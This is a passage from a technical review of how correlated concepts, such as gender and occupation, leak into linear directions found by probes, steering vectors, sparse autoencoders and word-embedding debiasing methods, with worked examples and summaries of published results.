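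A discriminant avoids some leakage by dividing by the variance in each direction, which is risky in a space with thousands of dimensions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe puts on each principal component of the internal vectors:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. If λ is zero, a component with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the target gets a weight of 10, while a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. An unpenalized probe can therefore consist mostly of directions along which the vectors hardly vary.

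Emneby and colleagues tested whether the model uses such directions. They fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B. For pairs of people, they then replaced the component of one person's vector along the probe direction with the other's, and checked whether the predicted birth decade moved to the second person's. With the unpenalized probe, the mean squared error was 13.7 squared decades, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 7.1 with the best ridge probe and to 6.4 with a direction trained directly on the results of such swaps.

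Overfitting explains part of this, since the unpenalized probe also predicted birth years poorly for people outside its training data. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalized probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and steering with it still did almost nothing. The experiments cover one language model and a numerical target. The researchers also chose the ridge penalty based on the intervention results, and ordinary cross-validation might choose a different one.

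The penalty also increases the leak from the correlated concept. Adding λ to every within-group variance of the discriminant has the same effect as extra noise, so the leak in the nurse example becomes 0.6 · (s + λ) / (s + λ + 0.16). With s = 0.01, the leak is 0.04 without a penalty, 0.24 for λ = 0.1 and 0.52 for λ = 1. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, where the leak is 0.6.

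Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, examined this range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. To compare steering vectors, they scaled them to change the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference of means as the directions that probed best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

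One reason for the difference is that a probe can use a direction only to cancel noise. Suppose longer sentences push the vector equally along u and a third direction t. Subtracting the reading along t from the reading along u then removes the effect of length, so u − t is a good probe for gender. But steering with u − t would also push the vector along −t, which is unrelated to gender.

These results don't show that the difference of means steers one concept without also moving correlated ones. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects on neutral sentences, which would not reveal such a shift. In the nurse example, the difference of means has the largest leak in the range, no matter how well it changes gender.

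### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem if they differ only in the target concept. If a pair also changes the occupation from engineer to nurse, its difference is u + v instead of u. If a tenth of the pairs do this, the average difference is u + 0.1v. In general, the coefficient on v is the share of pairs that shift towards nurse minus the share that shift towards engineer. The difference of means follows the same rule, because randomly pairing the 500 sentences about women with the 500 about men and averaging the differences gives the same u + 0.6v. The estimate depends only on which sentences go into the averages, so pairing helps only because it encourages researchers to hold everything else constant.

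*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to write the pairs of prompts from which a concept direction is estimated. These pairs may be biased, and according to the paper, a biased set gives an entangled direction. For example, if the old people in the prompts are mostly men, steering along the age direction will also change gender. The paper's remedy is to instruct the language model to write balanced pairs.

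Correlation can leak in even when the sentences are perfectly matched, because a model makes inferences about what the text leaves out. "He went back to work as a" and "She went back to work as a" differ only in the pronoun, but a model can use the pronoun to predict the occupation. If the model's vector records how likely each occupation is, and the model has learned the frequencies in the table, the vector will contain 0.2v after "He" and 0.8v after "She". The difference is u + 0.6v, the same as the difference of means over the unbalanced sentences. The model is still perfectly disentangled here, since each direction concerns one concept, but the pronoun is evidence about both.

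Park and colleagues designed their condition on pairs of contexts to exclude such cases. Formally, it requires that the second context make the target value more likely and that, for every separable concept Z,

P(W, Z | second context) / P(W, Z | first context) = P(W | second context) / P(W | first context)

This is equivalent to P(Z | W) being the same in both contexts. If gender and occupation both have exact directions among the output words, they are independent within every context, so P(Z | W) = P(Z). In that case, the swap from "He" to "She" fails the test because it changes P(Z).

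Without exact directions, however, some leaky pairs still satisfy the formula. Suppose every word expresses both a gender and an occupation, and that in both contexts nurse words make up 80% of the probability of female words and 20% of the probability of male words. If the first context gives "female" a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8, P(Z | W) is the same in both, so the pair satisfies the formula. But the probability of "nurse" rises from 0.32 to 0.68. The informal version of the definition would exclude this pair because it requires the two contexts to have the same distribution over all other concepts.

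Adding a vector can disturb other predictions even when its direction is correct. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) gives an example where ordinary steering from male to female raises the probability of the unrelated word "friend", and proposes a steering method that changes the distribution over other concepts as little as possible. This problem is separate from leakage because it concerns how to steer once the direction is known.

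A simple way to prevent the model from inferring the occupation is to state it, as in the pair "He is a nurse and" and "She is a nurse and". The researcher also has to read the vector after both the pronoun and the occupation have appeared, because in a language model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "She" cannot depend on the later word "nurse".

### What the remedies need

The most direct remedy is to compare women with men separately among nurses and among engineers. Because occupation is held fixed in each comparison, each one gives u, and so does their average. *No Training Wheels (2025)* uses the same idea to find the direction of an unwanted attribute, by taking the difference of means between groups that share a class but differ in the attribute.

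This requires every sentence to have an occupation label and every cell of the table to contain some sentences. It also makes the estimate noisier. The plain difference of means has a variance of 0.004s in each direction, not counting variance from the sampling of occupations, while the average of the two within-occupation differences has a variance of 0.00625s. Discarding sentences until each cell has 100 would also remove the leak, but it would increase the variance to 0.01s.

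The labels also need to be accurate. Suppose a random 10% of the sentences have the wrong occupation label. Among the sentences labelled "nurse", 97% of the women are really nurses but only 69% of the men are. The sentences labelled "engineer" have a gap of the same size, so the corrected estimate is still u + 0.28v, which contains almost half of the original leak.

Sometimes the unwanted concept is hard to notice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses steering vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on a two-label task. If most failures have the same label, the vector will mainly encode a preference for the other label, and may look as if it improves reasoning. The paper suggests balancing the labels among the successes and failures, or swapping the labels in the templates.

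Regression on both concepts is more practical when there are many concepts, since ten binary concepts already give 1,024 cells. The regression has to predict the internal vector from the labels, h ≈ a + W·b + Z·c, so that b estimates u, with the same variance of 0.00625s as before. Predicting both labels from the vector does not help, because ordinary least squares fits a separate probe for each label and both probes leak. Predicting gender from the vector and the occupation label together also gives u in this example, because the occupation label already provides the information that the probe would otherwise take from v.

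The regression above assumes that the effects of gender and occupation are additive. If a model represented "nurse" differently for women and for men, there would be no single occupation direction. The regression would average over the difference, while comparing the cells would reveal it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, provide evidence that estimating concepts jointly reduces leakage between correlated concepts. They trained image networks on simulated data, where they could determine how much each concept contributed to the internal vectors, and included irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12. With their own method, which divides the variance of the internal vectors among all the concepts at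 once, it increased by a factor of at most 1.2.

Researchers found the same problem in a skin-cancer classifier trained without any images showing a microscope lens. A linear probe for the lens scored higher when they made the lens more strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images, even though the classifier did not change. That correlation came entirely from the data they used to examine the network.

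Joint methods need more data than one might expect from fitting separate probes. In the simulations, the error of Rane and colleagues' method levelled off at about 250 examples, while a standard joint regression needed about 5,000 to do as well. Their method needs fewer examples partly because it assigns variance shared by several concepts to the strongest one. This assignment is a convention, and it would understate a weaker concept that the network does represent.

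Balancing and regression correct only for concepts that someone has labeled. If the sentences about women also mention children more often, and nobody has labeled mentions of children, the estimated gender direction will partly reflect that difference. Matched pairs don't require a list of such concepts, because the two texts in a pair differ only in gender. But someone has to write or check the pairs, and the texts have to state anything the model might otherwise infer from gender.

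### What the angle between two estimates shows

Leakage affects the angle between two concept directions twice, because each estimate contains part of the other concept. In the nurse example, the difference of means is u + 0.6v for gender and 0.6u + v for occupation. The cosine between them is 1.2 / 1.36 = 0.88, an angle of about 28 degrees, although the model's own directions are at right angles. More generally, two equally strong concepts that each split the data in half and have a correlation of ρ give a cosine of 2ρ / (1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.2.

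Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in image classifiers trained on CelebA, a dataset of photos labeled with 40 attributes. Their estimator amounts to a difference of means for two-valued labels. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar directions, and the table of cosines between directions resembled the table of correlations between labels. They describe this as entanglement in the network's representations. But a network with orthogonal attributes would produce the same resemblance, so we can't tell from the cosines whether the network or the estimator is responsible.

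In one steering example, adding the "necktie" direction to an image generator's internal vector also gave the person in the picture a moustache and glasses. The generator may be unable to add a necktie without the other two, or the "necktie" direction may have included components for moustaches and glasses, picked up from the photos of men used to estimate it.

To separate the directions, Erogullari and colleagues added a penalty for any pair that was not orthogonal. In the pictures they show, the new "necktie" direction added a tie without the other attributes, which suggests that leakage caused at least part of the problem. In the nurse example, a penalty of this kind could recover u and v exactly, since they are the closest orthogonal pair to u + 0.6v and 0.6u + v. But the penalty makes the directions orthogonal whatever the network does, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the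 network keeps the concepts separate.

An oblique angle between two estimated directions is therefore evidence of an entangled model only if the researcher has ruled out leakage. The simplest check is to re-estimate both directions from balanced cells. In the nurse example, the angle would go from 28 degrees to 90. If it stayed oblique in a real model, the remaining explanations would be that the model's directions overlap under the chosen inner product, that the labels contain errors, or that the two concepts share an unlabelled correlate.

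## Recovering separate concepts as their correlation rises

Balancing, joint regression and matched pairs remove leakage only if the data contain some male nurses or female engineers. As the correlation rises, these exceptions become rarer, and at a correlation of 1 there are none.

### How many exceptions a method needs

A concept direction is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) call a method identifiable if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true concepts except for their order and scale.

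In the imaginary model from earlier, gender moves a sentence's vector along u and occupation moves it along v. Without noise, the male engineers are at 0, the female engineers at u, the male nurses at v and the female nurses at u + v. These points are the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are the two concept directions. If every woman is a nurse and every man an engineer, only the opposite corners 0 and u + v remain. Every parallelogram with that diagonal fits the data equally well, so no method can find the sides without a further assumption. Assuming that u and v are orthogonal and equally long isn't enough, because in more than two dimensions infinitely many squares share the same diagonal.

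A single male nurse would supply a third corner, and three corners determine the fourth, so a few exceptions make separation possible in principle. With noise, a few are not enough. If we regress the vectors on correct labels for both concepts, the variance of the estimated gender direction is proportional to 1 / (n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of sentences and ρ is the correlation between the concepts. The table shows how many sentences we need to match the precision of 1,000 sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

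| Exceptions per 1,000 sentences | Correlation | Sentences needed | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 1,563 | 313 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 5,263 | 263 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 25,253 | 253 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 125,250 | 251 |

Once the correlation is high, the number of exceptions needed hardly changes as it rises further. The main difficulty is therefore collecting enough exceptions, and a large corpus may contain plenty. But the labels also have to be more accurate. With 10 exceptions per 1,000 sentences, an error rate of 1% in the occupation labels would add about 10 false exceptions.

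### Learning directions without labels

Many methods try to discover concepts from the vectors alone, which is harder even when the concepts are independent. If two independent concepts follow bell curves with the same spread, plotting one against the other gives a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the data cannot show which pair of perpendicular axes is the true one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to separate independent concepts without assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent concepts, but says a similar result probably holds for correlated ones.

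One classical method, independent component analysis, looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent. According to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), it recovers the concepts only if they are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. Binary concepts meet the second condition, but gender and occupation don't meet the first because they are correlated.

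Assuming that concepts are independent can lead a method to mix them when they are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove this for models that generate data from independent hidden variables. In the nurse example, a model with one variable for gender and another for occupation would generate 250 sentences about male nurses per 1,000, instead of the 100 in the data. It can match the data only if its variables mix the two concepts.

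Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on pictures of simple objects, with and without correlations between pairs of properties. In one set of pictures, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, the score for how hard the two were to separate was 0.38, compared with 0.08 for the same pair without the correlation and 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. In many of these models, one hidden variable followed the main trend and a second captured departures from it. Both properties were still recoverable, and regression on only 100 labelled pictures lowered the score to 0.17.

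*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated concepts cannot be put into statistically independent parts of a representation, even when every label is available. The paper recommends conditional independence instead. In the nurse example, the part for gender may be correlated with the part for occupation overall, but among women alone, the part for gender should carry no information about occupation.

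### Sparse autoencoders and feature hedging

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used unsupervised tool for language models. They rely on the assumption that only a few of a model's many concepts are present in any one piece of text. The encoder turns a model's internal vector a into a long list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = σ(E(a − b) + c), and â = Df + b

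E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets weak responses to zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training minimizes the squared error ‖a − â‖², usually with a penalty on the size of the entries in f. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one concept, although training uses no concept labels.

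An autoencoder with fewer features than there are concepts can fail to separate correlated concepts. Suppose it has only one feature in the nurse example, active on exactly the sentences about women. Squared error is smallest when the output for each group is that group's average vector, so minimizing it makes the feature's direction the difference of means, u + 0.6v. This direction has the same leakage, even though the autoencoder used no labels.

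In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect and demonstrated it in small experiments with two orthogonal concepts and an autoencoder with one feature. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched the first one. When the second concept occurred in 20% of the examples with the first and 10% of the others, the feature absorbed some of the second. A strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this, because a feature that responds to both concepts is active more often. When the two percentages were swapped, making the correlation negative, the feature absorbed a negative amount of the second concept, and no penalty helped. With two features, the autoencoder recovered both concepts despite the correlation.

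Hedging therefore requires a shortage of features as well as correlation. Chanin and colleagues think both are almost certain in language models, since even very large autoencoders seem to miss concepts. To measure hedging, they added 64 features to a trained autoencoder, continued training it, and checked whether the old features lost components to the new ones beyond what random change would explain. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer features, but still present with 65,536, the most they tried. In one case, an old feature for the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use mainly to link to style sheets, lost a component to a new feature for style sheets.

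That example is close to a hierarchy, in which one concept rarely occurs without the other. The measure doesn't separate such cases from pairs like gender and occupation, so we can't tell how much of the hedging comes from ordinary correlation. Making the autoencoder larger doesn't fully solve the problem, because with more features, a general feature may stop responding wherever a more specific one exists. For example, a feature for US cities may not activate on Detroit if Detroit has its own feature. This is called absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found that designs that reduce it make hedging worse.

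### Data from several sources

Mueller and colleagues list texts from several environments, meaning sources with different statistics, among the kinds of data that make concepts identifiable without labels. For example, suppose gender and occupation have a correlation of 0.2 in a second archive instead of 0.6, and everything else is the same. A reading that responds only to gender has a variance of 0.25 in both archives. A reading that responds equally to both concepts has a variance of 0.8 in the first archive and 0.6 in the second, not counting noise, because the variance of a sum depends on the correlation of its parts. A method could therefore search for readings whose variance stays the same across archives.

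The argument assumes that the model represents the concepts the same way in both archives, and that the frequency of each concept and the noise stay the same. If the second archive also had more women or longer sentences, the variances would change for reasons other than the correlation. Real archives differ in many ways at once, so a practical version would need weaker assumptions.

### Sparse changes between paired texts

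Joshi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in every concept. Their sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the two texts' vectors and describes it with as few directions as possible. Anything the two texts share cancels out, so the autoencoder only has to represent the concepts that vary within pairs, which may be far fewer than all the concepts in the model.

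They prove that this recovers the true directions, apart from order and scale, under these assumptions:

- The model represents concepts linearly, and the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than dimensions.
- The differences between texts cover every direction that the varying concepts span.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the second without changing the first. Two concepts may be correlated, but they must not always change together.
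- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The last assumption fails in the nurse example. If we draw pairs of sentences at random from the original 1,000, 32% of the pairs contain one sentence about a female nurse and one about a male engineer, so their difference is u + v, ignoring noise and sign. Gender alone changes in 16% of pairs, and occupation alone in another 16%. In 2%, the difference is u − v. Describing these differences takes an average of 1.0 directions per pair with u and v, but only 0.84 with u + v and v, because the most common difference now needs one direction instead of two. The sparsest description therefore merges "female" and "nurse". With random pairs, this happens whenever the correlation is above one third. If changes varied in size, a difference such as 0.7u + 1.3v would need two directions either way, and u and v would give the sparser description.

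Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept, one finds the feature whose values correlate best with the concept's labels, then averages these correlations over the concepts. A score of 1 means that each concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. These are results for Gemma-2-2B:

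| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, either or both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, at most one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies labelled with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage on correlated concepts comes from data in which no pair differs in both concepts, so every difference isolates one. Such pairs avoid the merging problem above, but somebody has to find or construct them. On the biographies, a probe with access to the labels did clearly better than the shift autoencoder, whose score varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.21).

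Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, use a model's behaviour instead of paired texts. Their example is a model that predicts from a biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but for occupations in the middle its answer depends on the person's gender. Changing only the gender can therefore change the kind of answer for some biographies, and changing only the occupation can do so for others. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept has at least one pair of behaviours where changing that concept alone can move a text from one to the other, and that the concepts affect the log-odds of each behaviour linearly. Under these assumptions, they prove that their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

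On vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for how far each learned dimension followed only one concept, while a similar method without the sparse-change constraint scored 0.05. The best pair of features from a public sparse autoencoder, chosen with the true labels, scored 0.76. But Goyal and colleagues simulated the salary answers in this test so that the assumption held, and they say it is difficult to check for a real model.

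### Raising the correlation step by step

Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between concepts in their generated sentences. Each sentence is labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A typical negative fantasy sentence is "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." The training set has 382,459 sentences. The team trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0. They then measured the mean correlation coefficient on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, so a tool that had relied on the correlation would score lower.

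Probes scored best at every correlation tested up to 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Their scores stayed level up to 0.5 and were lower at 0.9 and above. No correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 were tested, so the decline could start anywhere in that range, which includes the 0.6 of the nurse example. The sentences are simple, and the probes identified each concept almost perfectly when the concepts were uncorrelated. Probes on messier text might start to leak at weaker correlations.

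The sparse shift autoencoder was the best or close to the best of the unsupervised tools, and its scores stayed level as the correlation rose to 1.0. The Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest features for each input, also did well. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice and got broadly similar results.

The result at 1.0 probably depends on how the sentences were sampled, since no tool can separate two concepts that always occur together. According to the paper's appendix, the share of positive sentences was raised within science, but sentiment was sampled evenly in the other domains. If that was also true at the highest setting, every science sentence was positive, but so were a third of the sentences in news, fantasy and the other domains. With equally common domains, the ordinary correlation coefficient between science and positive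 sentiment would be only about 0.58. Positive sentiment would still vary independently of science in most of the data, which is what the shift autoencoder needs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because it requires changes that vary continuously in size and these concepts are categories.

Mueller and colleagues kept the language models frozen and changed only the sentences used to train the probes and autoencoders. The experiment shows that these tools can tolerate a fairly strong correlation in their own training data if the language model represents the concepts separately. It didn't test whether a language model would still represent them separately if its own training text contained the same correlation. Testing that would mean training several language models on text with different correlations and comparing their representations.

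### Features that read one concept but steer several

Mueller and colleagues also found that most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features. To test whether steering with these features would also affect only one concept at a time, they set the feature that best matched each concept value to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed.

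They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the total size of its effects on the values of all other concepts. Suppose a science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2, of positive sentiment by 1.5 and of past tense by 0.5. Its selectivity is 2 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 1. The averages were mostly lower than that:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
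|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. For a science feature, the side effects are spread over the seven possible values of voice, tense and sentiment, so a typical one would be about half as large as the intended effect. Some features were much more selective, and the highest-scoring shift-autoencoder feature for Pythia-70M reached 1.29.

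A stronger correlation in the autoencoder's training data did not consistently make steering less selective. For Top-K autoencoders, selectivity fell on Pythia-70M but rose on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the side effects were already present at a correlation of 0.1, so they must have some other cause.

Features can have large side effects without interacting with each other. Two features don't interact if steering both at once changes each concept by the sum of their separate effects. Suppose steering a science feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1.5, and steering a second feature raises them by 2. The science feature isn't selective, but if the two features don't interact, steering both raises the log-odds by 3.5. Mueller and colleagues found that such sums explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the measured changes in every condition they report, including those with a correlation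 of 0.9.

The absence of interaction is less surprising for the sparse shift autoencoders, which work on the final layer. The probes' scores are linear functions of that layer, so the effects of adding two vectors there add up almost automatically. The other autoencoders edit a middle layer, and their changes pass through the rest of the model before reaching the probes, so the result is more informative. Neither the absence of interaction nor evidence that two features occupy separate subspaces shows that a feature controls only one concept.

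Because a feature that detects a concept may not control it, Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. Steering with these features had larger effects but was slightly less selective. The steering strength may also have affected the results, since five times a feature's maximum activation pushes the vector well outside its normal range, where the model and the probes may behave differently. They steered only with autoencoder features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes, which were better at reading the concepts, would also give more selective steering directions.

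## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings and what remains

Researchers can use a concept direction to steer a concept, or to delete it by removing each vector's component along that direction. When the concept is correlated with others, it is hard to say what the deletion should achieve. Debate about this began with gender in word embeddings, which are fixed word vectors like those word2vec learns from co-occurrence.

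### The 2016 method

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News articles and scaled every vector to length 1. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The occupations that leaned furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those that leaned furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

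To find a gender direction, they took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and ran a principal component analysis on them. One component, g, explained most of the variance. They then neutralized every word that is not gendered by definition, by removing its component along g and scaling the rest back to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

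"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" removes the gender direction from words like "nurse", which then no longer leans towards "she", but keeps it in words like "queen". To decide which words should keep it, the paper uses dictionary definitions to pick 218 gendered words, then trains a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary of three million.

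The last step, equalizing, handles word pairs that differ in more than gender. "Babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", partly because the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differed outside g. Equalizing replaces the parts of these two vectors outside g with their average, so the vectors differ only along g and every neutralized word is equally similar to both.

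Bolukbasi and colleagues had the embedding generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the gender direction was removed and in 6% afterward. After the removal, the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by at most 0.4 points.

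They also described "indirect bias", an association between two gender-neutral words that comes from gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the procedure, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity gender should explain, and they described the improvement as qualitative.

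### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the procedure hides gender bias instead of removing it. They tested the 2016 embedding and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, labelled the rest as male-biased or female-biased by their original position along the difference between "he" and "she", and checked whether the debiased vectors still revealed these labels.

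| Test | 2016 method, before | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the bias labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the label of new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between old bias and neighbours' bias, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

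In the clustering test, an algorithm divided the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without using the labels. Chance accuracy would be about 50%. The classifier test used the 5,000 most biased words, with 1,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. The classifier was nonlinear (a support vector machine with a radial kernel), so its success doesn't show that a linear probe could recover the labels.

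The neighbour tests also cover words without extreme gender bias. For each word, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of its nearest neighbours were male-biased and compared that number with the word's original bias. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

They also repeated three association tests, using first names instead of words that the debiasing handles well, such as "girl" and "brother". In both embeddings, female names were still more strongly associated with family than with careers, and with the arts than with mathematics or science. All the associations were statistically significant, one only narrowly (p = 0.047). The paper reports no figures from before debiasing for these tests, so they don't show how much the associations weakened.

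One reason so much survived is that deleting g barely changes the similarity between two neutral words. Leaving aside the rescaling, their inner product falls by the product of their components along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average component of 0.08 for 327 occupations. Two occupations that both lean towards "she" by that amount lose only 0.0064 in similarity.

### Why occupation gives gender away

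In the imaginary model from earlier, the vector of a sentence is W·u + Z·v plus noise, where W is 1 for women and Z is 1 for nurses. Deleting u removes the model's whole representation of gender and leaves Z·v, which represents occupation. A clustering algorithm would still separate the nurses from the engineers, and its clusters would match gender 800 times in 1,000, even though no gender direction remains.

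Gonen and Goldberg's figures are mostly higher than 80%, but a classifier could reach such accuracy by combining several attributes that correlate with gender. If three attributes each predicted the right label 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Five would give 94.2%. The labels also apply to words rather than people, so a classifier can predict a label by recognizing the word. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "nurse" and "engineer", and their vectors, averaged over sentences, are 0.8u + v and 0.2u. Deleting u leaves v and 0, which are still easy to tell apart, and "nurse" is the only female-biased word, so telling them apart is enough to predict the label.

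The results in *Lipstick on a Pig* therefore have at least two explanations. The embedding may spread gender over several directions, of which g is only the strongest. The 2016 data give this some support, since the difference vectors of the ten pairs were not exactly parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues also cite an earlier proposal by Schmidt to delete one direction per gender pair. Alternatively, g may capture gender, and the remaining directions may represent separate concepts, such as sport or childcare, that carry information about gender. The most male-biased words included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the most female-biased included "mums" and "breastfeeding", so clusters of such words could be clusters of topics.

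Comparing words on the same topic would help to tell the explanations apart. If the embedding spreads gender over several directions, a word's original bias should still be predictable within a topic. If the bias can be recovered only from the topic, predicting it should be much harder. Gonen and Goldberg did not run this comparison, and their main concern applies under either explanation, since a program that screens CVs could favour men by rewarding words associated with men. But the difference is crucial to whether separate concepts have separate directions, because under the second explanation the embedding is already disentangled.

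### Repeated projection

Because gender can remain predictable after one direction is removed, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues remove directions repeatedly in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights. It then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than chance. They argue that one round is not enough because several directions can each partly reveal gender.

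When concepts are correlated, the later rounds can delete the wrong one. Suppose each classifier in the nurse example is a linear discriminant, and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The first classifier finds roughly u + 0.04v, which is almost pure gender. Removing that direction leaves occupation almost intact, and occupation still predicts gender, so the second classifier finds a direction close to v. Removing this direction too leaves no information about either concept in the vectors, although the model had represented them separately.

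Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that repeated projection needlessly harms useful parts of the vectors that are orthogonal to the target concept, according to *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). When Belrose and colleagues used repeated projection to try to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that each projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero. It proposes following the gradients of a nonlinear classifier instead.

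A single projection can be enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender if it removes the right direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed the difference of means between the two gender groups. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Repeated projection scored better on a test of gender associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the researchers doubt that it was removing subtler forms of bias.

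### Erasing all the linear information

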